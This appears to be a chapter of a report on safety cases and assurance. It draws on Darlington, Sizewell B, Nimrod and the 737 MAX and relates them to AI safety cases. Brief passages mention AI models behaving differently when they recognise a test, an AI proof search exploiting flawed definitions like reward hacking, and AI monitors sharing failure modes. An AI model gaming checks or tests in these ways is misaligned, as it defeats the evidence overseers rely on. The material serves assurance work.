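Tests would miss this fault unless somebody tried a pressure of exactly 10.0. The comparison finds it because the rows cover every possible pressure. But the comparison only checks the code against the written requirement, so it cannot reveal whether the reactor needs to shut down at 9.5 instead. At Darlington, the modelling claim that the requirement suited the reactor depended on the experts who wrote the description.

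The regulator was satisfied that the software would work safely and granted a provisional licence in 1990. The licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because evaluating even a small change might have meant repeating the whole verification. Ontario Hydro also had to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it. The plant had been ready to run, and Wassyng and colleagues call the delay extremely costly. They attribute much of the difficulty to verifying the software after it was finished.

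Lawford and Wassyng date the redesign to the 1990s in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*. The engineers made verification part of development, checking the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, so each step was much smaller than the original verification step. They structured the software so that each likely change would affect only one module. They also proved results for ranges of constants, so changing a constant within its range required no new proof.

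Some incentive theorems have a similar advantage. The result about the redesigned recommender still holds after any change that leaves its diagram correct. The evidence that the trained network behaves like the theorem's agent is less durable, because retraining can change all of the network's parameters at once.

The regulator's staff rechecked a "slice" of the work on the redesigned systems rather than all of it. They went through the slice in detail with the developers, who could not predict which one it would be. Wassyng and colleagues consider this an excellent model, provided the regulator already has confidence in the people and the process. Reviewers of AI safety cases could do the same by waiting until a case is complete and then following one claim down to the raw test results.

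### Sizewell B

The government told Parliament that Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, would have two protection systems (Hansard, 1989). A computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones.

In an open letter reported by The Independent, the British Computer Society argued that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. The government said in Hansard's *Sizewell B* that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software until the company had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from prototype to finished product.

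*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts examined the finished code using static analysis, which studies a program without running it. They used MALPAS, a tool that can compare what a program does with a mathematical specification. Analysing the source code left a gap, because the plant runs the machine code stored in its memory chips. Ward cites a 1992 paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers on showing that the two are equivalent.

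The engineers also ran the system. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe tests planned for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment. In October 1993 the BBC covered an official report on the software. According to a reader's summary in The Risks Digest (1993), the report rated the software highly but expressed doubt that it could achieve the level of safety claimed.

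ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, gives the figures behind the final argument. Together, the two systems had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs protection. Typically, the computerised system was allowed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the secondary system 1 in 10,000. The secondary system's simple hardware therefore had to be ten times as reliable as the software, which many people had analysed.

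Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently. If a shared cause disables both once in a million demands, the total failure probability is about 1.1 in a million, or 11 times the target, and making either system more reliable on its own would barely reduce it. Nuclear Electric's justification relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based, which left few ways for a software fault to affect both.

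The argument would have been much weaker with two software systems. A British study group set up in 1995 warned against assuming that different programs fail independently. Separate teams can misread the same requirement, for example. The group's final report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), calls claims of extremely high reliability based on such independence "not believable". ONR still treats the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question and expects a simple hardware backup when one computer system is not reliable enough.

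The same problem arises when one AI model monitors another, especially if the two share training data or a base model. The small, verified shutdown module that Carey proposed for AI agents is closer to Sizewell's backup than a monitoring model is.

### The two kinds of evidence in the British rule

ONR's guide asks for two "legs" of evidence. The first, production excellence, requires developers to follow good practice from specification to commissioning, manage quality properly, and test every function. The guide gives 12 months as an example of how long a complete reactor safety system should run on site before active commissioning.

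The second leg is independent confidence-building, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product. They should use different methods from the supplier's where reasonably practicable, and must also check that the specification is adequate. A formal proof can belong to either leg, depending on who produces it and when.

Inspectors may ask less of one leg if the other is especially strong, but both must be sound. If the independent checks find many faults, similar ones may have gone undetected. The operator must therefore correct the known faults, go back through the production process to look for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

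Even with both legs in place, operators can claim only limited reliability for a computer system, and the limit depends on how important the system is to safety.

| Safety class | Failure probability normally accepted | Lowest claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Statistical tests can support these figures. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 1% after about 46,000 tests. If the system passes them all, the operator can claim with 99% confidence that its failure probability is no worse than 1 in 10,000. About 7,000 tests are enough for 50% confidence. Showing 1 in 10 million with 99% confidence would take about 46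 million tests, which helps explain why nobody tried to support Sizewell's overall target by testing alone.

This has led to arguments over the cost of testing. When EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment for the UK version of their EPR reactor, ONR still expected 50,000. By the formula, 5,000 tests without a failure would give only 39% confidence in the 1-in-10,000 figure.

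The calculation also depends on conditions that AI systems often break. The tests must match real demands, occur in proportion to how often those demands arise, and always start with the system in the same state. Somebody must be able to tell whether the system responded correctly. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks the first condition, and an agent that remembers earlier work may not start each test in the same state.

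Regulators want different kinds of evidence because each leaves gaps that another may cover. A proof covers every input but shows only that the program meets its specification. Tests run the compiled code on the real hardware, but only for a sample of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that such a sample reveals less about software than it would about a bridge, because software's behaviour can change abruptly between two almost identical inputs. An ONR research report concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately enough. Under the British rule, how much confidence two methods give together is mostly a matter of judgement rather than calculation.

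But the two legs can still share a mistake. In the invented pressure example, the specification sets the threshold at 10.0 when the program should act at 9.5. Testers who take the threshold from the specification will pass the faulty program, and a proof against that specification will also succeed. The independent team therefore has to question the specification as well as the code.

The rule is still in use. For Hinkley Point C, which will be the first new British nuclear plant since Sizewell B, Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reported plans for the largest formal proof yet with MALPAS. ONR (2024) inspected the functional testing of the same protection system in Germany that March and described testing as a significant part of the system's safety justification. When ONR assessed another design, the UK HPR1000, it noted significant shortfalls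 in production excellence for the main protection platform. The company had found these itself and planned work to fix them. ONR also accepted that design's hardware-based secondary system as adequately different from the main one.

For an AI system, an incentive theorem would mostly support the production leg, because it gives a reason to choose one training objective over another. Evidence for the independent leg would have to come from outsiders testing the model that the company is about to release. ONR normally wants these checks done on the final delivered product, so by the same standard, results from an earlier version of a model would need separate justification.

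### Faults in verified systems

The best-known study of how software fails despite being proved correct examines distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data and answer requests. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

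Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the file system and other software. Verdi's proof, for instance, assumed that a server's log would be intact after a crash. But a server that crashed while saving its log could leave an incomplete entry, which made it crash again during recovery.

Three bugs were in specifications. One specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once. If a customer's phone sends "withdraw £50" twice because the network is slow, a program that meets such a specification could still take £100. The remaining two bugs were in the verification tools, one of which could report a successful check after the theorem prover had crashed.

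The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. The study covers only three academic prototypes, so its bug count cannot give a failure rate for verified software in general. The study is more useful for showing reviewers where to look. The researchers' toolkit for testing the boundaries between verified and unverified parts could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

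The recommender's main weakness, the training data of its click model, was also at a boundary. An agent that writes code or handles files has more boundaries, including the tools it calls, the logs that monitors read, and the pipeline that retrains it. Each boundary should have an entry in the assumption register and a test that deliberately breaks the recorded assumption.

The two bugs in the tools support advice from the Darlington engineers. Wassyng and colleagues say that a proof from an unverified theorem prover needs further evidence, such as a second proof from a different prover. They add that most certification authorities do not let a tool do a job alone unless the tool is qualified to the same level as the system it checks.

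### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a much larger role for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

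Suppose an AI system decides how much water to pump into a town's tank each day. The tank can hold 100 units and now contains 50. The world model predicts that the town will use between 40 and 60 units, and the specification requires the level at the end of the day to be between 20 and 100. If the system pumps in x units, the level will be between x − 10 and x + 10. The verifier can therefore approve any plan with x between 30 and 90.

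The verifier in this example checks only the plan, not the network that produced it. Even a network with bad intentions could only choose among approved plans, so the safety case relies much less on the learning claim. The incentive theorems do not have this advantage. However, the verifier's guarantee depends entirely on the world model and the specification. If firefighters raise the day's use to 80 units, a plan with x = 30 empties the tank, even though the proof was correct.

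In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody has models or measurements good enough to support strong guarantees about something as complex as the human body. Supporters of formal verification reply that every engineering guarantee is relative to a model, and that a world model can use wide ranges where knowledge is poor. They would also monitor the real system and switch to a simple fallback when events depart from the model.

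Wider ranges rule out more plans. If the model allows the town to use 40 to 80 units, plans between 50 and 90 still pass. If it allows anything from 0 to 100, no plan passes, because any plan small enough to avoid an overflow could leave the tank too low. Widening the ranges to be cautious can therefore make a system useless well before the model covers every emergency.

Another objection is that nobody can write a formal definition of harm that covers everything people care about. Supporters suggest starting with narrow tasks whose limits engineers can state, and using AI to help with the modelling and proofs. This seems right for water tanks, power grids and much software. It does little for a general assistant that advises millions of people, because the specification would have to define which effects on a person are acceptable.

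The nuclear record supports the narrow version of the proposal. Engineers at Darlington had precise requirements and a small program that did one job, but they still needed tests and a regulator's audit. ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies even to software that has passed rigorous analysis, which is a reason to be cautious about the word "guaranteed".

### When AI writes the proof

By 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs too long for anyone to read in full. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in a language like Lean, so a reviewer who trusts the kernel doesn't need to read the steps. The reviewer then mainly has to check that the formal statement, with all its definitions and assumptions, matches what the safety case requires.

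A proof assistant's kernel will accept a theorem that is true but useless. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that no recommender of a certain type gains by changing its users' opinions. If the formal definition of that type accidentally contains two conditions that no recommender can meet together, the theorem is true only because no recommender fits the definition. The kernel will also accept a proof that relies on an extra axiom somebody has added, so reviewers need a list of every axiom used.

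Reviewers can test a formal definition on cases with known answers. In the two-post example, the definition should imply an incentive under the original objective and none under the redesigned one. A second team could also write the statement independently, as at Darlington, and ask for a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

These checks matter more when an AI system searches for the proof. A human mathematician who notices that a theorem follows too easily from a badly written definition will probably say so, but a system trained only to satisfy the checker has no reason to, and may exploit the flaw because it makes the proof easy. This is the same problem as reward hacking, with the proof checker in place of the reward model.

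Machine checking would still catch some of the errors that have occurred in AI safety theory. A proof checker would probably have rejected the first proof of the main debate theorem, which used a mistaken definition of stability. But it could not have determined whether real research questions meet the corrected definition.

Faster proofs could also let regulators relax the restriction in Darlington's first licence. If an AI system can redo a proof overnight, an operator can change verified software without repeating months of manual analysis. Testing would take longer than the proof, because ONR requires engineers to retest a system after correcting any failure. If they must again show with 99% confidence that the new version has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, they need to run another 46,000 tests without a failure.

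## The Nimrod safety case that missed the danger

Like nuclear protection software, the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft was supposed to have an independent check. The adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, approved the work without reading the reports behind it. Eighteen months after the safety case was finished, a fire on a Nimrod killed all 14 people on board. The safety case had already listed this fire hazard as number H73.

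The main account is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave wrote after a two-year inquiry for the Defence Secretary. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

### The fire over Afghanistan

Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, had been in service since 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Helmand Province, as Haddon-Cave (2013) describes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of finishing a mid-air refuelling, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar. The crew could not have fought the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage they couldn't reach. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about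 3,000 feet.

The fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling, according to the Review's executive summary (Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*). It got into a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay and touched a duct that carried very hot air. Three design changes had created this danger. In about 1969 engineers fitted the duct, in about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that used its hot air, and in about 1989 they installed permanent refuelling equipment.

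After the Review, the Ministry of Defence set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* states that it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. If so, the valve that released the fuel and the duct both worked as designed, and a hazard search limited to what happens when each part breaks would miss this accident. To find the hazard, somebody had to notice that the valve was just ahead of the bay, and that fuel running back along the fuselage could seep in through the joints. Crews had already seen fuel leave this valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back.

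### What the authors wrote about the hazard

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005. The Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, put its cost at more than £400,000. Regulations made such cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, deciding how to rate the risks that BAE had left outstanding.

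BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not dealt with them, and 30% "unclassified". For many of them it recommended only further work. H73, the risk of a fire started by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. The project team later rated it "tolerable".

The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that were wrong, and four of them bear directly on this hazard.

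| According to the safety case | In fact |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
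| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

A reviewer could have refuted the leak figure in a minute. At one leak per million hours, the fleet would need to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks. Even an aircraft that never landed would fly only 8,760 hours a year, so this would take more than 3,400 aircraft. Perhaps the figure applied to each coupling separately. If every Nimrod had 100 couplings (an invented number), 30 leaks a year would still require about 34 aircraft that never landed.

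The people who wrote the safety case did not involve the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based. Aircrew would have known when the duct was hot, and mechanics would have known how often the couplings leaked. Haddon-Cave (2017) also says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few people at the base knew the safety case existed.

The claim about fire suppression was probably the most harmful, because a reader who believed the aircraft could put out a fire had little reason to ask how one might start.

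### Three organisations sign off

BAE presented its work at handover meetings in 2004. According to Haddon-Cave, it gave the impression that the task was complete, and it deliberately withheld how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. He describes the analysis as rushed and full of factual errors.

The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the work, with too little supervision. It also departed from its own safety management plan and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. After accepting BAE's work, it rated the outstanding risks on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate basis.

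QinetiQ never established exactly what its role was. The representative it sent to the critical handover meeting had been briefed too little and asked no searching questions. QinetiQ then signed off without reading any of BAE's reports.

Each organisation had reason to think somebody else had done the checking. The Ministry had paid the manufacturer to do the analysis and had an adviser whose agreement looked like independent confirmation. The three signatures therefore provided much less assurance than three separate reviews would have. A reviewer of an AI safety case should ask what each person who signed it read.

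The people doing this work were also under pressure. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of a chapter of the Review, describes shrinking resources, constant reorganisation and growing demands on the aircraft between 1998 and 2006. One target was to cut the cost of military logistics by 20%. Without delays to the replacement aircraft, XV230 would probably have been scrapped by September 2006.

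### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thinks the safety case suffered most from a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved saw their task as documenting what they already knew, so they had little reason to investigate open hazards or check old documents against the aircraft.

The Nimrod's safety record was less reassuring than it seemed. The Military Aviation Authority mentions three earlier Nimrod losses, after bird strikes, a stall, and a fire that the crew could not suppress. Nimrods had also leaked fuel for decades, and people had come to see the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a wake-up call. In modern safety-case terms, the rupture was a defeater for the claim that the ducts were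 safe.

Even a spotless record would have been weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Suppose the fleet had flown 400,000 hours, an invented figure, without this kind of fire. An aircraft that averages one such fire every 400,000 hours would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that time. If a safe aircraft would certainly have had a clean record, the fleet's record scores about 0.46 on the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, where the maximum is 1.

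But the Nimrod had changed between 1975 and 2005. It was older and had two further modifications, and the RAF was using it heavily in Afghanistan and Iraq. If only the last 40,000 hours were flown under comparable conditions, the dangerous aircraft would have a 90% chance of a clean record over those hours. The score then falls to 0.05, which is almost no evidence.

### The Review's criticisms and what became of them

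Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally and called the result "paper safety". In his 2017 speech, he listed twelve shortcomings.

1. The documents are too long and repetitive.
2. Their language is obscure.
3. Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones.
4. Cases for old aircraft mostly collect design documents from decades ago.
5. Project teams hand the work to consultants who may never have seen the aircraft.
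6. Operators and maintainers contribute too little.
7. The cost is out of proportion to the risk.
8. Authors describe the aircraft as designed and ignore its age.
9. Authors write to satisfy a rule, and tend to give customers the answer they want.
10. Auditors check the process and not the substance.
11. Authors argue that the aircraft is safe when they should be asking what could make it unsafe.
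12. Nobody uses the document afterwards.

The twelfth was almost literally true of the Nimrod, because only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to its safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million.

Witnesses had already made several of these complaints to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had described seven similar traps in 2008. One is a diagram in which the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" simply points to the hazard log. The diagram looks complete even when the mitigation isn't, and readers have to open the log to find out. Haddon-Cave, who had seen GSN diagrams several yards long, warned that their complexity gives false comfort.

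He still wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them invaluable when used properly. He recommended bringing the work in-house, giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role, and making the documents shorter and easier to understand. Each aircraft would have a single case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

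In December 2009, Haddon-Cave noted that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (*Nimrod Review*, 2009). The new name was among the four it rejected. The Defence Secretary's reason was that changing names would add confusion and the Ministry could achieve the same purpose without it (MAA External Audit Panel, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*). Haddon-Cave had also wanted the regulator to own the cases, but the people responsible for operating the aircraft own them and the regulator audits them. This seems the better arrangement, since a regulator would find it hard to criticise its own case.

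By 2012 the new regulations were in place and front-line staff were increasingly involved, but the audit panel had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. The Military Aviation Authority's later manual suggests that the old habits lasted. The Authority's audits found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. The manual also still defines a safety case as a compelling case that a system "is safe", whereas Haddon-Cave had proposed "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable), the British legal standard.

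Renaming the safety case a "risk case" might have helped a little, but it would not have made anyone read BAE's reports, and a case with 40% of its hazards open could still have gone through the same meetings.

### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She warns that making such an argument may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe and overlook evidence against it, because engineers whose job is to argue for safety have a conclusion before they start.

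She also worries about reviewers. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarises her view that regulators come to share the presenters' way of thinking when they should act as adversaries. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, describes how this could happen. A reviewer receives hundreds of pages by dedicated experts, understands perhaps half of them, and is inclined to believe the conclusion because so much work went into it. The contributor thinks this is a real bias but would not call it confirmation bias.

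In one of several replies from safety engineers, White (2014), who has written safety cases, accepts in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that authors set out to argue for safety but says they can claim only what the evidence supports. That fairly describes good practice, but the Nimrod safety case claimed a fire suppression system that did not exist.

Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is so serious, the engineers who certify civil aircraft aren't badly affected by it. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* similarly argues that any psychological effect should be equally strong whether or not the documents count as a safety case. The Boeing 737 MAX's assessment relied on a mistaken assumption about pilots, which suggests that civil certification has the problem too. This weakens Ladkin's suggestion that the bias is minor, but supports the view that abolishing safety cases would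 not remove it.

The fullest reply comes from Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for ten years after the Piper Alpha disaster. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he grants that Leveson's points about confirmation bias are important, but argues that this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so heavily on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He considers the Nimrod an example of a badly flawed regime and thinks Leveson gives it too much weight. He also disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, saying that she gives no source for it and that North Sea data do not support it.

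Wilkinson and Leveson disagree less than they seem to. If safety cases work only when someone capable challenges them, a regime with weak reviewers is dangerous, and the Nimrod had weak reviewers. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias, so it would be unwise to rely on authors to correct it themselves.

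Confirmation bias could explain why the authors accepted a leak rate of one in a million hours despite years of contrary records, but not why BAE concealed the number of open hazards or why QinetiQ signed without reading. Preventing those failures requires honest disclosure and reviewers who do their job, whatever form the argument takes.

### Whether safety cases make systems safer

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) find only weak evidence for the value of safety cases. All three research safety at York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to want this result. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after development ends, but consider confirmation bias a credible concern.

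The most relevant study Habli and colleagues found, a 2017 report for NASA, relies on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own work. Other publications describe successful projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel. Habli and colleagues call these accounts little more than detailed anecdotes, because the projects differ too much to compare.

Accident records are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose an industry has one major disaster every ten years on average, and safety cases cut that rate in half. The chance of no disasters in 20 years would be 37% with safety cases and 14% without them. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only modest evidence that safety cases worked, and other changes over the same period would make that evidence hard to interpret.

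There is some evidence of smaller benefits. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. Opinions on whether the regulations had improved safety culture were mixed, though generally positive.

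Habli and colleagues argue that safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money. They outline a study of aircraft software in which engineers would use a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, or the standard records that aviation rules require. Researchers would first measure the engineers' understanding of how software could contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a clearer, more rigorous argument makes little difference for a familiar braking system but reduces accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

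If that is right, safety cases may be most useful for new technology like frontier AI, but nobody has yet run the study. Habli and colleagues also suggest that too much formal mathematics could do harm by making communication harder and hiding uncertainties that are difficult to formalise. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, but anyone who puts an incentive theorem in a safety case should take it seriously.

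### A theorem in place of the flying record

Suppose the designers of the recommender system already believe that it doesn't manipulate its users, and they then prove that a system with their diagram gains nothing by changing users' opinions. Like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, the theorem could easily reduce the remaining work to documenting what everyone thinks they know.

The theorem would be weaker evidence about the trained system than the flying record was about the Nimrod, since the RAF learned at least a little about the real aircraft from that record. But the theorem's assumptions are explicit, so reviewers can look for one that fails, whereas nobody had written down what would have to stay the same for the Nimrod's record to remain a good guide.

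Misplaced confidence also affects how people read later evidence. Suppose a user survey gives a result that is five times as likely if the recommender is shifting opinions as if it isn't. A reviewer who was 75% confident that it wasn't would now be about 38% confident. A designer who was 99% confident because of the theorem would still be 95% confident, and would probably look for a fault in the survey. Both updated correctly, but the designer started out too confident by treating a formal claim as if it also established the modelling and learning claims.

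The designers can reduce this danger by deciding before the survey how large a shift would make them withdraw the claim. They should write that figure in the safety case, where reviewers can see it. Otherwise they will be tempted to dismiss any shift as unimportant.

The errors in the Nimrod case also suggest whom to ask about the assumptions. The imaginary fire suppression system resembles a diagram that omits an arrow the real system has. The claim that the duct was hot only during engine start resembles a claim that the click model never changes, when engineers retrain it every week on live clicks. Those engineers would spot that error at once. They and the staff who handle user complaints should check the assumption register themselves, and their objections should reach the person who accepts the residual risk.

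That person also needs to know what is unfinished. A claim that "the team has addressed all residual assumptions", with a link to the register, would repeat Kelly's example. It would be better to state on the first page how many assumptions remain open and which of them could defeat the top claim. If BAE had been required to do this for hazards, it could not have used a presentation to hide the Nimrod's open ones without writing down a false number.

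Some safety engineers also recommend a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. For the recommender, a separate team with full access to the training data and logs would try to show that the system does shift users' political opinions. The team should get credit for a convincing countercase even if it delays the release. A similar team working on the Nimrod could have started with the hazards that were open and unclassified, including H73.

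## The Boeing 737 MAX assessment and its assumption about pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX without a safety case in the British sense. The FAA requires manufacturers to show that a design complies with a long list of regulations. For safety-critical systems, they usually do this with a system safety assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail, classifies each failure by how bad its result would be, and shows that the worse failures are rare enough.

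Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would notice a certain failure and correct it within seconds. The assumption did not hold on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 or on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died. The learning claim in an AI safety case is also a prediction about an agent's behaviour, and it can go wrong in similar ways.

### MCAS and the four seconds

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail).

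The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it started when a single sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the reading stayed high, so a sensor stuck on a high reading could trigger it repeatedly.

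American assessments rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control. With that rating, MCAS did not need a second sensor to check the first.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could overcome it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim the aircraft (adjust the stabiliser until they no longer had to push or pull on the controls), and would follow memorised procedures.

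The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities including the FAA, to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the expected response time to FAA guidance for test pilots. When they test a malfunction, they often allow one second to recognise it and wait three more before reacting. Manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a prediction that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

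The panel found no studies that supported the four seconds. In a NASA study, airline pilots had responded much more slowly, even to events they expected. The three-second figure dates from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The guidance also required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the standard figure without justifying it.

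### How the function grew

MCAS originally worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots had found the MAX handled poorly near a stall. The new limit was 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

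MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would reach the old limit in about two seconds, sooner than a pilot was expected to react. Reaching the new limit took about nine seconds, so how far the stabiliser moved now depended on how quickly the pilot reacted. Boeing reassessed only some of what depended on the old design.

| Item | What happened after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Hazard rating | Pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the rating at "major" |
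| System safety assessment | Boeing left it at revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds; the aircraft flew with revision E |
| Analysis of combined failures | Boeing did not update it, because its worst case was already catastrophic |
| Certification plans | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
| Pilots' operating manual | Boeing removed the references to MCAS; the FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign |

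In its analysis of combined failures, Boeing considered only the worst sensor problem, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It did not separately examine a false reading from one sensor while the other worked normally, as happened on both flights that crashed.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would fully undo each of them. But if a crew undoes only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, five activations leave the stabiliser as far out of position as one uncorrected activation.

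### What the simulator tests left out

To test pilots' responses, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the force on the control column and see the nose drop. The test did not simulate the other effects of a failed sensor, which would have made the column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the crews who later faced a real failure. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test the response to MCAS activating, whatever the cause.

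Even in these tests, Boeing recorded that a response of more than ten seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. It recorded a typical response time of about four seconds. If "typical" means the median, half the responses took longer than the design allowed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeated the test result in six updates of its records between 2015 and 2018 without giving it to the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to report it.

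The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions about pilots with what three crews did, and none of the three responses matched. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The day before, a different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. The captain of the Ethiopian Airlines flight partly countered the first activation and stopped the second.

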